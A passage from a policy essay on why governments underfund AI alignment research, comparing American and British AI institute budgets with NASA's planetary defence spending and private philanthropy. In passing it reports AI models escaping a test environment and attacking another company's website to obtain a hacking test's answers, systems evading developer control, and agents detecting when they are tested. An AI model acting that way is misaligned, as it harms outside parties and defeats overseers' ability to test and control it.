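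Olson and Zeckhauser also describe a case in which countries do not cut back when their allies do more. From 1941 to 1944, Britain kept up its war effort as the United States added more strength to the Allied side. In an emergency, a country may use all of its allies' help to become safer rather than to save money. A government that saw AI as that kind of emergency would not cut its alignment budget when another country increased its own.

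### What American officials say

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a research programme on interpretability (understanding how AI systems produce their behaviour), control, and robustness against deliberate attacks. It put DARPA in charge, working with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The plan's recommendations are not legally binding, as IFP notes, but the agencies followed this one and announced a programme called AI Forge in June 2026.

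Much of AI Forge is alignment research, although its official purpose is national security. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the guide for universities that want to take part, defines AI control as techniques for building systems that reliably carry out human intent. It warns that developers may reward the wrong thing in training, or that a system may learn something that works in training but fails badly in a new situation. Another project would build secure environments for AI agents on the assumption that an agent's goals may differ from its operator's. A third would develop tests that still predict an agent's real behaviour when it has learned to recognise that it is being tested.

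The guide's case for public money is that companies underinvest, not that other countries do. DARPA says that these problems have no immediate commercial payoff, so private industry leaves them "underfunded and under-explored". It presents the research as a way to make American AI dominance more secure, and hopes that early results will persuade companies to invest in the same problems. In its announcement of the programme, DARPA also says it expects the work to speed up the use of AI by industry and federal agencies. The United States would keep most of these benefits.

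Despite worries about helping rivals, participants in the programme will be expected to share what they produce, preferably under open-source licences, according to *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*, a guide from EverGlade, a firm that advises applicants for federal money. Research shared on those terms would be close to a global public good, even though officials justified it by its value to the United States.

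AI Forge is small, however. Individual projects will last up to a year and cost between $750,000 and $3 million, or somewhat more, according to DARPA's request for information. Twenty projects at $3 million each would cost $60 million, about one-fiftieth of the lower estimate of the spending that would be best for Americans.

*Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, an article by the Washington advocacy group ARI, takes the launch of AI Forge as a sign that the administration understands the need for this research. The title refers to an incident that OpenAI announced in July 2026, in which two of its models escaped a closed test environment and attacked another company's website to get the answers to a hacking test. ARI argues that only the federal government can fund research on reliable AI at the necessary scale, which implies that the United States should pay regardless of what other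 countries do. The launch does show that some officials recognise the problem, but it is little evidence of how much Congress or the White House would spend on it.

In June 2026, a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorise a larger budget for CAISI, $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to provide the money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. He said nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman also wanted more money but did not want to endanger the bill. Both gave domestic reasons for their caution.

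### Why Britain spends more

A Cabinet Office spokesperson said in 2026 that Britain's AI Security Institute is the best funded in the world and that no country can tackle the risks of AI alone, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the American centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's funding. (The $15 million given earlier includes loan money.) The American centre has no permanent director, and the administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

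This is a more serious problem for the theory than Portugal was. Portugal spent a high share of a small income on defence, but the United States still spent more than 200 times as much. Britain spends more on its AI institute than the United States spends on its centre, even in absolute terms. Counting other American programmes narrows the gap. Federal Budget IQ reports that Congress set aside at least $55 million in 2026 for AI research and measurement at the standards agency that houses the centre, apparently including the centre's own money. That would raise American spending from about 50 cents to $1.80 for every $1 million of national income, which is still about a twelfth of what Britain spends on its institute relative to income.

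One possible explanation is that the two governments disagree about the risk. Britain has about a fifth of America's population, so it would be the "larger" country in Olson and Zeckhauser's sense only if its government valued the research more than five times as highly per resident. That could happen if British ministers put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and American officials put it below 0.2%. In the calculation behind the $3.4 billion estimate, the best budget is proportional to the risk, so the $173 million that the United States spends, by the broad count, would be about right for someone who thought the risk was 0.05%.

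Public statements give this explanation some support, but not all American officials seem to hold such a low estimate. President Trump has taken a mostly hands-off approach to AI safety. In September 2026, after alarming reports of systems escaping their developers' control, he asked companies for "tremendous self-policing", and his administration has not said how it will monitor them, according to ABC News. He has also commissioned a report on the risks from his science advisers. Self-policing is hard to reconcile with DARPA's view that companies neglect some of the most important research. If the government is relying on anyone else to pay, it is mainly American companies, and DARPA has explained why they will not do enough. Any resulting shortfall is part of the domestic gap.

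Britain may also be funding the research to gain influence. Olson and Zeckhauser observe that an ally may contribute more in return for more say in what the alliance does. Britain has few leading AI developers of its own, but its respected AI Security Institute gives it early access to new systems and gives other governments a reason to listen. The institute considers it part of its job to inform allied governments about new risks. When HM Treasury announced the extra £120 million, it said the money would keep Britain at the forefront of understanding AI and that the wider security package would give investors confidence to build there. Britain would keep many of those benefits even if other countries learned from its research.

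This influence has limits because Britain's access to foreign companies' models depends partly on their goodwill, and a larger budget cannot guarantee that access. The Cabinet Office said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but AJ Bell also cites a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute.

A third possibility is that Britain spends more because the United States spends so little. In the alliance model, a smaller country has more reason to pay when the largest one does not. Britain announced its increase in October 2026, months after the American centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. The timing fits, but HM Treasury cited British security and industry as its reasons, and one budget is not enough to show that Britain was responding to American cuts.

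The comparison is also less relevant to free riding than it appears, because both bodies spend much of their money on testing, and confidential test results are not a public good. If the American centre keeps its results secret, Britain has to run its own tests or persuade the Americans to share, so a large British testing budget is compatible with the theory. A small American testing budget suggests that the United States neglected testing even though it could have kept most of the benefits.

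Published research is a fairer comparison, and the two countries may be closer there. The AI Security Institute has reported more than £15 million (about $20 million) in grant funding, though not all of it is for alignment. Ten AI Forge projects at $2 million each would match that. Britain would still be well ahead relative to national income, but the United States would no longer be leaving this kind of work to a smaller ally. In August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the programme's website, listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects.

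## Planetary defence as a precedent

The United States already pays for most planetary defence, a global public good that involves finding asteroids and comets that might hit the Earth and, if necessary, changing their course. A country that pays for this can't keep the benefit to itself. A very large asteroid would threaten everyone wherever it landed, and Chevalier notes that even if an asteroid would destroy only a city, astronomers may not be able to identify the impact area until very late.

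### From a law to a programme

Congress took an interest in asteroids after a series of alarms. After a comet hit Jupiter in 1994, Congress asked for a survey of objects at least a kilometre wide, according to The Planetary Society's *How Planetary Defense Grew More Than 4000% in 15 Years*. The asteroid Apophis passed close to Earth in 2004. The next year, a new law required NASA to find at least 90% of near-Earth objects 140 metres or more across by 2020.

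For the next five years, NASA spent less than $4 million a year on the search, less than its headquarters staff spent on travel, according to The Planetary Society's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*. The money paid for time on ground-based telescopes, which struggle to detect such faint objects. In 2010 the White House proposed a fivefold increase, and the budget kept growing.

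Chevalier dates serious work on asteroid deflection to 2015, when NASA set up its Planetary Defense Coordination Office and began funding the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART). In 2022 the DART spacecraft hit an asteroid and changed its path. The asteroid was large enough to destroy a city but posed no threat to Earth. The European Space Agency launched Hera in 2024 to examine the results.

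The largest item in NASA's planetary defence budget is now NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope designed to find objects that ground-based telescopes miss. The coordination office struggled to fund it until 2019, when a National Academies study endorsed it and NASA's administrator backed it (*Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor*). Limited funding then raised its cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and delayed its launch from 2026 to 2028, according to the NASA inspector general's report *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025).

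NASA now hopes to launch the telescope in September 2027. NASA (2026) reported in October 2026 that the telescope's sunshade was nearly ready. The telescope will need 10 to 12 years of observations to meet the 90% goal, so NASA will probably reach it in the late 2030s, almost two decades after the deadline. According to the NASA OIG website, the agency is about 45% short of the goal.

| Period | NASA's planetary defence budget |
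|---|---|
| Five years after the 2005 law | Under $4m a year |
| 2019 | $150m |
| 2024 | $297m |
| 2026 (requested) | $304m |
| 2028 (projected) | $81m |

The last three figures come from NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025). The projected fall in 2028 is mostly due to the end of construction spending on NEO Surveyor, but the inspector general adds that NASA has planned no further missions to find or deflect asteroids.

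### The 2026 and 2027 budgets

In early 2025, astronomers calculated that the asteroid 2024 YR4 might hit the Earth in 2032. They put the chance as high as 3% in February, before further observations ruled out an impact. The Space Review reports that a congressman asked at a House hearing later that year whether NASA should spend more on asteroid defence. The White House was then proposing to cut NASA's science budget by 47%.

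Congress rejected most of that cut. The table compares what the White House requested with what Congress provided for 2026 and what a House committee approved for 2027. The figures come from *You just saved NASA's budget* (2026) and *House Appropriators advance key NASA funding bill* (2026), both by Jack Kiraly of the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration.

| | 2026 request | 2026 final | 2027 request | 2027 House committee |
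|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEO Surveyor | $266m | $300m | $284m | $284m |
| Mission to study Apophis | 0 | $20m | 0 | $20m |
| All NASA science | $3.9bn | $7.25bn | $3.9bn | $6.0bn |

Congress gave most of NASA's science missions more than the White House had requested for 2026, so the extra $34 million for NEO Surveyor was not necessarily a response to the asteroid 2024 YR4. The White House's support for the telescope may not reflect concern about asteroids either. Dreier (2026), in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, observes that two other missions close to launch also kept their funding. The White House also twice tried to cancel the mission to Apophis, an asteroid that will pass within 20,000 miles of the Earth in April 2029.

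Congress has not yet settled the 2027 budget. It passed a stopgap that funds the government until 11 December 2026 (Smith, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, 2026). A Senate subcommittee has since proposed $7.43 billion for NASA science, more than the House committee did (Smith, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*, 2026).

### Why the money came late

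NASA's spending on planetary defence rose from $3.3 million to $137.8 million in 15 years. In *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew by More Than 4000%* (2023), Casey Dreier, the Planetary Society's head of space policy, finds that the main arguments for it stayed the same throughout. Near misses and the comet that hit Jupiter led to new policies, but funding depended on events inside the government. He wrote in the society's *The Space Advocate* (2023) that "saving humanity wasn't enough". Planetary defence got funding because it was useful to other government initiatives in the short term.

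Free riding is a poor explanation for this history. Americans' share of the benefit from asteroid defence was about the same in 2019 as in 2009, but the budget was 40 times larger. There is also no sign that another country was paying for the search while NASA neglected it. Most of the early shortfall was therefore probably a domestic gap. Public opposition doesn't explain it either, at least in recent years. Chevalier cites a 2023 survey in which 60% of American adults called asteroid defence a top priority for NASA and 9% thought the agency should not do it.

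If alignment research follows the same path as planetary defence, its budget may depend less on the case for preventing a catastrophe than on its other uses to the agencies that fund it. DARPA's AI Forge programme fits this pattern, because officials justified it as a way to secure American dominance in AI.

### Is $0.75 million per life too little?

Chevalier uses the American budget to work out what value the government implicitly placed on each life. She starts with two estimates of risk. In any year, there is about a 1-in-20,000 chance of an asteroid causing mass casualties in one area and a 1-in-700,000 chance of one that might end civilisation. The United States covers about 2% of the Earth's surface, so she counts 2% of the local risk and all of the global risk:

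0.02 × 1/20,000 + 1/700,000 ≈ 2.4 in a million per year

She guesses that NASA's work has halved this risk, a reduction of 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years, or about 4,100 fewer expected deaths among 340 million Americans. She puts the cost at $3 billion, so the government paid roughly $0.75 million for each death prevented. Her benchmark is $7.5 million per death prevented, based on the value of a statistical life that Jones applied to AI.

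The $3 billion figure looks reasonable. Chevalier called it generous in 2025, because she estimated that the country had spent less than $2 billion from 2015 to 2024 and about $300 million in 2025. Adding the 2026 budget and the 2027 request brings the total close to $3 billion.

But the estimate of deaths prevented is too high. The calculation treats an asteroid that destroys one American city as though it killed the entire US population. If it killed a million people instead, halving that risk for ten years would prevent about 5 expected deaths, not 1,700. With this correction, the implied value of a life rises to about $1.2 million, still only a sixth of the benchmark.

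It is harder to say whether NASA halved the remaining risk. The asteroid that DART moved was far smaller than one that could end civilisation, and NASA cannot deflect an object it has not found. Congress first asked for a survey of the largest asteroids, which are easier to find, in 1994, so some of the reduction in risk probably came before the spending that Chevalier counts.

The programme's value for money depends on this guess. At the government's own standard of $7.5 million per life, a $3 billion programme has to prevent 400 expected American deaths to break even. Over ten years, the risk of a civilisation-ending impact amounts to about 4,900 expected American deaths, so the programme breaks even if it removes about 8% of that risk. If it removed half, its benefits would be about six times its cost.

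The ten-year limit biases the result in the other direction, because Chevalier assumes that the reduction in risk is permanent. If the benefit lasted fifty years and cost nothing to maintain, the programme would have to remove less than 2% of the risk to break even. Maintenance isn't free, but counting the benefit beyond ten years makes it more likely that the money was well spent.

The $0.75 million is also an average over the whole programme, so it doesn't show whether the last dollar was worth spending. Suppose the first $1 billion prevents 2,000 deaths and the next $1 billion prevents 133. The average cost per death prevented is then about $0.94 million, but the second billion prevents deaths at $7.5 million each, so a government using that figure as its benchmark should stop there. Chevalier avoids this problem by assuming that every dollar buys the same reduction in risk. She acknowledges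 that the true returns may be lower, but still thinks the country probably spends too little.

The history of NEO Surveyor is stronger evidence of underspending than the calculation is. A shortage of money delayed the telescope by two years and added $600 million to its cost, so the government is paying more for the same protection and getting it later. Any government that wanted the telescope would have done better to fund it on time.

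### Europe and other countries

By Chevalier's generous estimate, the EU spends $193 million a year on planetary defence, about half as much per person as the United States. Europe covers a similar share of the Earth's surface, so it faces a similar risk of a direct hit. Europe's income per person and the value studies place on a European life are both about half the American figures. Relative to those figures, Europe and the United States underspend by about the same amount.

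The European figure of $193 million a year is probably too high, since it would cover Hera's entire cost of about $398 million in about two years. If Europe spread that cost over five years, it would spend about $80 million a year, or 18 cents per EU resident, compared with 88 cents per American. The United States would then spend about two and a half times as large a share of its income on planetary defence as Europe. That is closer to Olson's theory, which predicts that the party with the most at stake will pay more than its share.

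Chevalier says that other countries are not spending meaningfully. She gives no figures for them, and her claim may be unfair to China and Japan, which have large space programmes. But if NASA and the European agency account for nearly all the spending, the world has bought its protection very cheaply. With 8 billion people at risk and Chevalier's assumption that the danger has halved, American spending plus Hera comes to about $60,000 per death prevented, even ignoring local impacts. Many countries with lower incomes would value a life at less than the United States does, but few would go as low as $60,000.

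Chevalier takes this pattern as a sign that free riding could also be a problem for AI. The low spending outside the United States and Europe is consistent with free riding, since a country can count on American telescopes whether or not it contributes. But the low spending may also have domestic causes, as the early American shortfall did.

Free riding has not stopped the two main funders from working together. Europe designed Hera to investigate the results of DART, and NASA appointed American scientists to join the Hera mission. NASA's planetary defence budget roughly doubled between 2019 and 2024, while Europe was preparing Hera, so there is no sign that European spending crowded out American spending. This isn't a strong test, because Hera adds to NASA's work instead of replacing it.

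### How AI differs

The asteroid case supports the prediction that one rich country will pay for a global public good when a single effort can protect everyone. The United States acted late and probably spent less than its own cost-benefit standard would justify, but it built most of the programme without an international agreement to share the cost. Alignment research hasn't had the same support, even though the danger may be far greater. The $300 million that Congress gave NEO Surveyor for 2026 is about 20 times the budget of CAISI, the American centre that tests AI models. Jones's 1% risk from AI, if it applies to a single decade, is 700 times the chance of a civilisation-ending asteroid impact over the same period. Even an AI risk of 0.01% would be seven times the impact risk.

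This may be partly because asteroid risk is easier to measure. Astronomers can calculate the chance that a particular object will hit the Earth and revise it as they observe more, as they did with 2024 YR4. No comparable method exists for AI, where estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Chevalier asks how voters could judge whether policymakers are spending enough when the probability of disaster is subjective and uncertain. In September 2025 she noted that Congress and the president maintained planetary defence spending in their 2026 budgets while reducing spending on AI risk.

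Planetary defence also has a clearer goal than alignment research. Because the 2005 law set a numerical target and a deadline, an inspector general can tell Congress how far behind NASA is. A legislature could set targets for some alignment work, such as the share of deliberately planted flaws that a testing method must catch, but nobody can count the ways future AI systems might go wrong.

Planetary defence now has a technique that works. Chevalier thinks the chance of safely deflecting an asteroid, given several years' warning, may eventually approach certainty. But when Congress passed the 2005 law, nobody had deflected one, and NASA had to pay for DART to find out whether it could. Alignment research today is more like planetary defence in 2005, so the lack of a proven method is not a good reason to refuse funding. It does make the cost harder to predict, and a successful method might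 need further work with each new generation of models.

Commercial incentives also differ between planetary defence and AI alignment. No company earns money by making asteroids more dangerous, and few would pay to deflect them, so governments have to fund the work but face little opposition to it. AI companies fund some alignment research, but they also profit from developing more powerful systems, and governments want the resulting growth. An alignment programme therefore competes for staff and computing power with work expected to bring quick returns.

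A country that free-rides on alignment research may also add to the danger by building risky AI systems of its own, whereas a country cannot make an asteroid more dangerous by ignoring it.

Delaying work on AI risk is also likely to be much more dangerous than delaying asteroid defence was. Seventeen years passed between the 2005 law and the DART test, and the chance of a civilisation-ending impact in that time was about 1 in 40,000. If the risk of a catastrophe from AI is 1% per decade, the chance of one during an equally long delay would be about 1 in 60.

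## Why legislatures fund AI capability ahead of safety

Most of the shortfall in American spending on AI safety probably has domestic causes, as did the shortfall in spending on planetary defence in its early years. Voters, companies and budget rules all give legislators reasons to neglect alignment research, and some of these pressures also make AI capability easier to fund.

### Benefits that voters can see

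A legislator who brings a supercomputer to her district can take credit for the building and the jobs, but if alignment research prevents an accident, nobody learns which accident it prevented or who deserves the credit.

The best evidence on how voters respond to this difference comes from disaster policy. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared county results in American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in future damage.

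On this estimate, the United States was spending far too little on disaster preparation for its own good, because at the national optimum the last dollar would have avoided only about a dollar of damage. Free riding between countries can't explain this shortfall, because preparing Florida for a hurricane mostly protects Americans. The problem could be worse for AI, since hurricanes are common enough for voters to see what preparation achieves, whereas a catastrophic AI accident may have no precedent. But few voters would notice a research budget of $100 million, so a legislator who wanted one would risk few votes by supporting it.

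Local projects compete with AI safety for federal money. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, houses CAISI, the federal centre for testing advanced AI. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a hearing on research budgets, shows that Congress raised NIST's budget from $1.16 billion in 2025 to $1.85 billion in 2026. But $663 million of the 2026 money was for one-time projects that Congress had chosen, while CAISI was to get at most $10 million. Without those projects, NIST's budget would have risen by only $27 million.

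Members of Congress usually request such projects for their own states and take credit for them. In *Van Hollen, Alsobrooks Announce Over $50 Million for Maryland Public Safety*, the office of Senator Chris Van Hollen, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that handles the same spending bill, announced $58.7 million from it for 39 projects in Maryland, nearly six times CAISI's maximum. These projects show that Congress can find money when a member has a local reason to ask for it, but most of them probably have nothing to do with AI, so they aren't evidence that Congress prefers capability to safety.

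### Who asks for the money

Suppose a $100 million subsidy would be split equally among five AI companies. Each would gain $20 million, so each could afford to hire lobbyists. An alignment programme that brought Americans $3.4 billion in benefits would be worth 34 times as much, but that comes to $10 per person, and hardly anyone will lobby Congress for $10. Mancur Olson's theory of collective action predicts that the small group of companies will organise and the much larger public will not.

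This is also free riding, but among citizens of one country rather than among governments, because each person can leave the lobbying to someone else. The resulting shortfall is part of the domestic gap, so a treaty that shared research costs between countries would not remove it.

The record of who testifies to Congress gives some indication of whom legislators hear from. Stanford HAI counted 5 witnesses at AI-related hearings in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Their backgrounds also changed:

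| Witnesses at AI hearings | 2017–18 Congress | Congress that began in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 13% | 37% |
| Government | 35% | 10% |
| Academia | 26% | 15% |
| Other, including nonprofits | 26% | 38% |

The figures are only weak evidence that industry steers money towards capability. Industry's share nearly tripled, but the "other" category also grew, is slightly larger, and includes some nonprofits that campaign for AI safety. The figures also don't show what anyone asked for, and a company witness may support public research that would make the company's products more reliable.

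The fall in the government's share may matter more. IFP argues that companies keep secret much of what they know about advanced AI, and that officials rarely brief policymakers because the government has too few experts. Legislators then have trouble judging how much research the country needs. Hiring more government experts would help, but CAISI lacks the money to do so.

### The race with China

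Competition with China gives legislators a national security reason to fund capability. In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion to increase the use of AI in government-backed science, while its senior science adviser told Congress that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The administration had asked for $4.0 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF), down from $8.8 billion. The NSF funds much of America's university research, so a cut of that size could take more money from alignment researchers than a larger CAISI budget would give them.

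The same rivalry can also help safety work. The White House asked Congress to cut NIST's budget for 2027 by more than half, but to raise CAISI's to $27 million. The House Science Committee's briefing quotes the official justification, which was that the extra money would speed up innovation and strengthen America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". The increase would pay for 34 new posts in NIST's AI work. About $11 million of it would go to testing American and foreign systems, and $5 million to research and to publishing evaluations of advanced models. (The administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its capability reports two months after making this request.)

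Officials who justify safety work as a source of national power will favour the parts that add to that power. Testing Chinese models for hidden weaknesses fits this justification well. A theoretical result that Chinese developers could apply as easily as American ones is harder to justify on these grounds, though such results are the clearest global public good in alignment research.

### Budgets that last a year

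Alignment projects may take several years, but Congress usually sets agencies' budgets one year at a time, and often late. The 2027 financial year began in October 2026 under a stopgap law, and Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* notes that the year's funding levels are still unsettled. Stopgaps generally hold agencies to the previous year's rate of spending. This makes it hard to hire for new posts, and researchers with offers from AI companies are unlikely to wait.

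The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* calls CAISI's present funding precarious and recommends a multi-year appropriation for an expanded centre. To examine the internal workings of companies' most advanced models, the centre would need computers secure enough to stop a foreign government from stealing the models, and these would take years to prepare.

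Yearly budgets affect both capability and safety work, so they can't be the main reason why capability gets more money. They probably hurt safety research more, since a finished supercomputer keeps running if the next budget is late, while a research team may break up. But some useful work fits into short grants. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) cites an earlier NSF programme of small, fast grants where more than 10% of projects led to transformative results. It proposes a similar scheme for AI reliability and security, combined with research fellowships, at about $40 million a year.

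### Safety as a word for regulation

CAISI's history shows how research money can get caught up in a dispute about regulation. The Commerce Department announced the centre in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Over the next year, the institute gathered more than 280 organisations into a consortium and signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It also published two evaluations of new models, and in one, researchers used publicly known methods to bypass the safeguards on an Anthropic model.

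The companies took part voluntarily. But the institute was also part of the Biden administration's AI policy, which included an executive order requiring companies to share test results with the government. Many critics thought that requirement stretched the Defense Production Act, a law meant for national emergencies. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI* (2025) argued that Congress should make the US AI Safety Institute permanent and fund it properly, but called its name a misnomer. It said the word "safety" suggested "science fantasy" fears of AI destroying humanity and distracted policymakers from real problems, such as hacking and biological weapons. Britain had already replaced "safety" with "security" in its own institute's name, and in June 2025 the American commerce secretary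 dropped "safety" too.

The new name may have helped politically. In June 2026, the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill that would make the centre permanent as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The committee described the centre's purpose as evaluating risks to national and economic security, and stressed that cooperation with companies would be voluntary. But the name alone did not increase the centre's budget, which was about $10 million in mid-2025 and which Congress capped at the same amount for 2026.

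Legislators also tend to put research and regulation in the same bill. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, includes a section on the testing centre. Roll Call reports that the draft would also override many state AI laws and set safety provisions for the most advanced models. Few members object to a testing centre, but many have strong views on whether states should regulate AI. If the centre's funding depends on this bill, disagreement over state regulation could block it.

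### What Congress gave the American centre

Obernolte and other House members first tried to establish and fund the institute through a spending bill in 2024. He promised in February 2025 to try again. Meanwhile, the centre's money came from NIST's budget, over which Congress and the White House disagreed sharply:

| NIST's total budget | White House request | House | Senate | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
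| 2026 | About $0.83bn | $1.28bn | $1.61bn | $1.85bn |
| 2027 | $0.85bn | About $1.0bn | $1.1bn | Not settled |

For 2026, the White House wanted to cut NIST by $325 million from its 2025 level. A House subcommittee approved an increase of nearly $123 million, according to MeriTalk. The Senate Appropriations Committee proposed more, and the final bill went higher still. The dispute was mostly about NIST's other work. The instructions that came with the final bill, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, set a minimum for NIST's AI research and measurement ("no less than" $55 million) but a maximum for the centre most concerned with dangerous systems ("up to" $10 million).

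The House Appropriations Committee approved the House bill for 2027 by 32 votes to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill would give NIST around $1 billion. Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill* (2026) calls this a cut of $160 million, which is roughly right if the one-time projects from 2026 are left out. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the Senate bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, mentions AI only once, in a list of fields where the United States should stay ahead, and does not mention the centre.

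These are the main figures proposed for the centre itself:

| Source of the figure | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Congress, maximum for 2026 | $10m |
| House Science Committee bill, 2027–2032 | $20m |
| IFP, minimal version of the centre | $26m |
| White House request for 2027 | $27m |
| Federation of American Scientists, expanded centre | $67m–$155m |
| IFP, enough for all its tasks | $84m |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100m |

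Including loan money, the centre has about $15 million for 2026. The Federation of American Scientists would also spend $155 million to $275 million to set up its version. That version would do more than IFP's, including warning the president of urgent threats and funding research on alignment and control.

The House committee's $20 million is less than the White House requested, even though the committee's chairman and the bill's sponsor wanted a higher figure. Obernolte also proposed removing the bill's limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew that amendment too because he didn't yet know the right number. These outcomes seem to reflect a shortage of people who would insist on safety more than opposition to it.

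Congress is not solely responsible for the low budget. IFP estimates that NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over about 70% of the agency's $1.1 billion research account. Raising the centre's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9% of that flexible money. The administration could do much of this without a new law, though other NIST programmes would lose funding.

The House committee also voted 29–0 for a bill that would make permanent a programme giving academic researchers access to computing power, data and software for AI. Obernolte said researchers needed these resources to develop "safe and trustworthy AI", but the programme would support capability research as well. Another of the committee's bills would have the NSF train people to build trustworthy systems. ARI wants Congress to pass the Reliable AI Research Act as a first step towards funding research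 on understanding AI systems, aligning them and defending them against attack. It cites the Human Genome Project as evidence that the federal government can pay for a large public good.

### Public opinion and the incidents of 2026

Some evidence suggests voters would support more safety spending. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI development. Kraprayoon cites another poll in which only 32% of Americans said they trusted AI, and argues that more people would adopt it if it were more reliable.

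Neither poll asked people to choose between safety research and other spending. A voter can want strict rules without caring whether CAISI gets $10 million or $84 million. Planetary defence was also popular in surveys, but its budget depended mainly on what happened inside the government. Public support makes a larger alignment budget politically safe, but legislators need another reason to pass one.

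Alarming events may give legislatures a reason to fund AI safety. In Britain, the October 2026 funding package followed an outbreak of software flaws that took government websites offline. Most of its security money was for cyber defence and biosecurity, but the AI Security Institute also got a large increase. The timing fits Healy and Malhotra's finding that governments have more to gain from responding to a disaster than from preparing for one. It also shows that a smaller incident can lead governments to spend money on preventing a larger one.

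The American response has so far produced more meetings and proposals than money. IFP reports that after the release of two models with advanced hacking abilities in spring 2026, the White House set up a task force and financial officials called in the heads of banks. Obernolte proposed his $100 million in June, and ARI called for more federal research after the OpenAI incident in July. But the White House had requested $27 million for the centre before any of this happened, and Congress has not yet agreed a budget for 2027.

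### Whether legislators are right to be sceptical

A legislator might also withhold money from alignment research because she doubts it is worth funding. Brookings called the risk of out-of-control AI destroying humanity "speculative and distracting". Nobody can say how much a given research programme would reduce the danger, and companies may relabel capability work as safety to get grants. If these doubts are justified, the level of funding that best serves the country's own interests is low, and much of the apparent gap between that level and current spending disappears.

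The doubts are weaker against a small programme than a very large one, because a government can learn from the small programme's results before spending more. At $10 million per life, $84 million breaks even if it prevents about eight expected American deaths. If the risk of an AI catastrophe over the decade is only 0.01%, the spending would have to remove about 1/4,000 of that risk. Much of the centre's work would also be useful to someone who gave no weight to extinction. Brookings dismissed that risk and still wanted Congress to fund the centre, because companies rushing to release new models can neglect hacking and biological weapons.

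Scepticism also doesn't explain why legislatures prefer to fund capability, because the returns on capability are uncertain too. A new computing centre may sit idle or become obsolete within a few years. But a legislator can see the computers arrive, while a successful alignment programme may leave her with nothing to show. Obernolte was right that nobody yet knows exactly what the American centre needs, but even IFP's minimal version would cost $26 million, so that uncertainty is a poor reason to keep the budget at $10 million.

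## Philanthropic and company money for alignment research

Private donors now appear to spend far more on AI safety research than the American government does. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and bringing new people into the field. It committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026.

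An often-repeated estimate is that the world spent just over $100 million on AI safety research in 2024. Coefficient's commitments alone were higher, so the estimate was either too low or used a narrower definition. It is also badly out of date now.

### How much private donors give

The table combines Coefficient's own totals with figures for other donors from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving grants.

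| Donor | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351m | Over $1bn | Its own projection |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | Its giving from January to June, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250m | A guess from its grants so far and its plans for all causes |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m | $100m | A plan mentioned in a job advertisement |
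| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | The middle of its planned range |
| Four smaller funders | $16m | $50m | Plans and guesses |
| Total | About $490m | About $1.8bn | |

The totals are rough, and some money may appear twice because these donors sometimes give through one another. The bulletin also lists a higher 2025 figure for Coefficient, $400 million, which is the sum of the public grants from two Coefficient funds.

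Both totals include a lot besides alignment research. They also count promises, some covering several years, rather than spending. For example, Coefficient's 2026 total probably includes a three-year, $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and doesn't mainly do alignment research. But even if only a quarter of the $1.8 billion is for alignment, that is about $450 million, or 30 times the 2026 budget of CAISI, the American centre for testing advanced AI.

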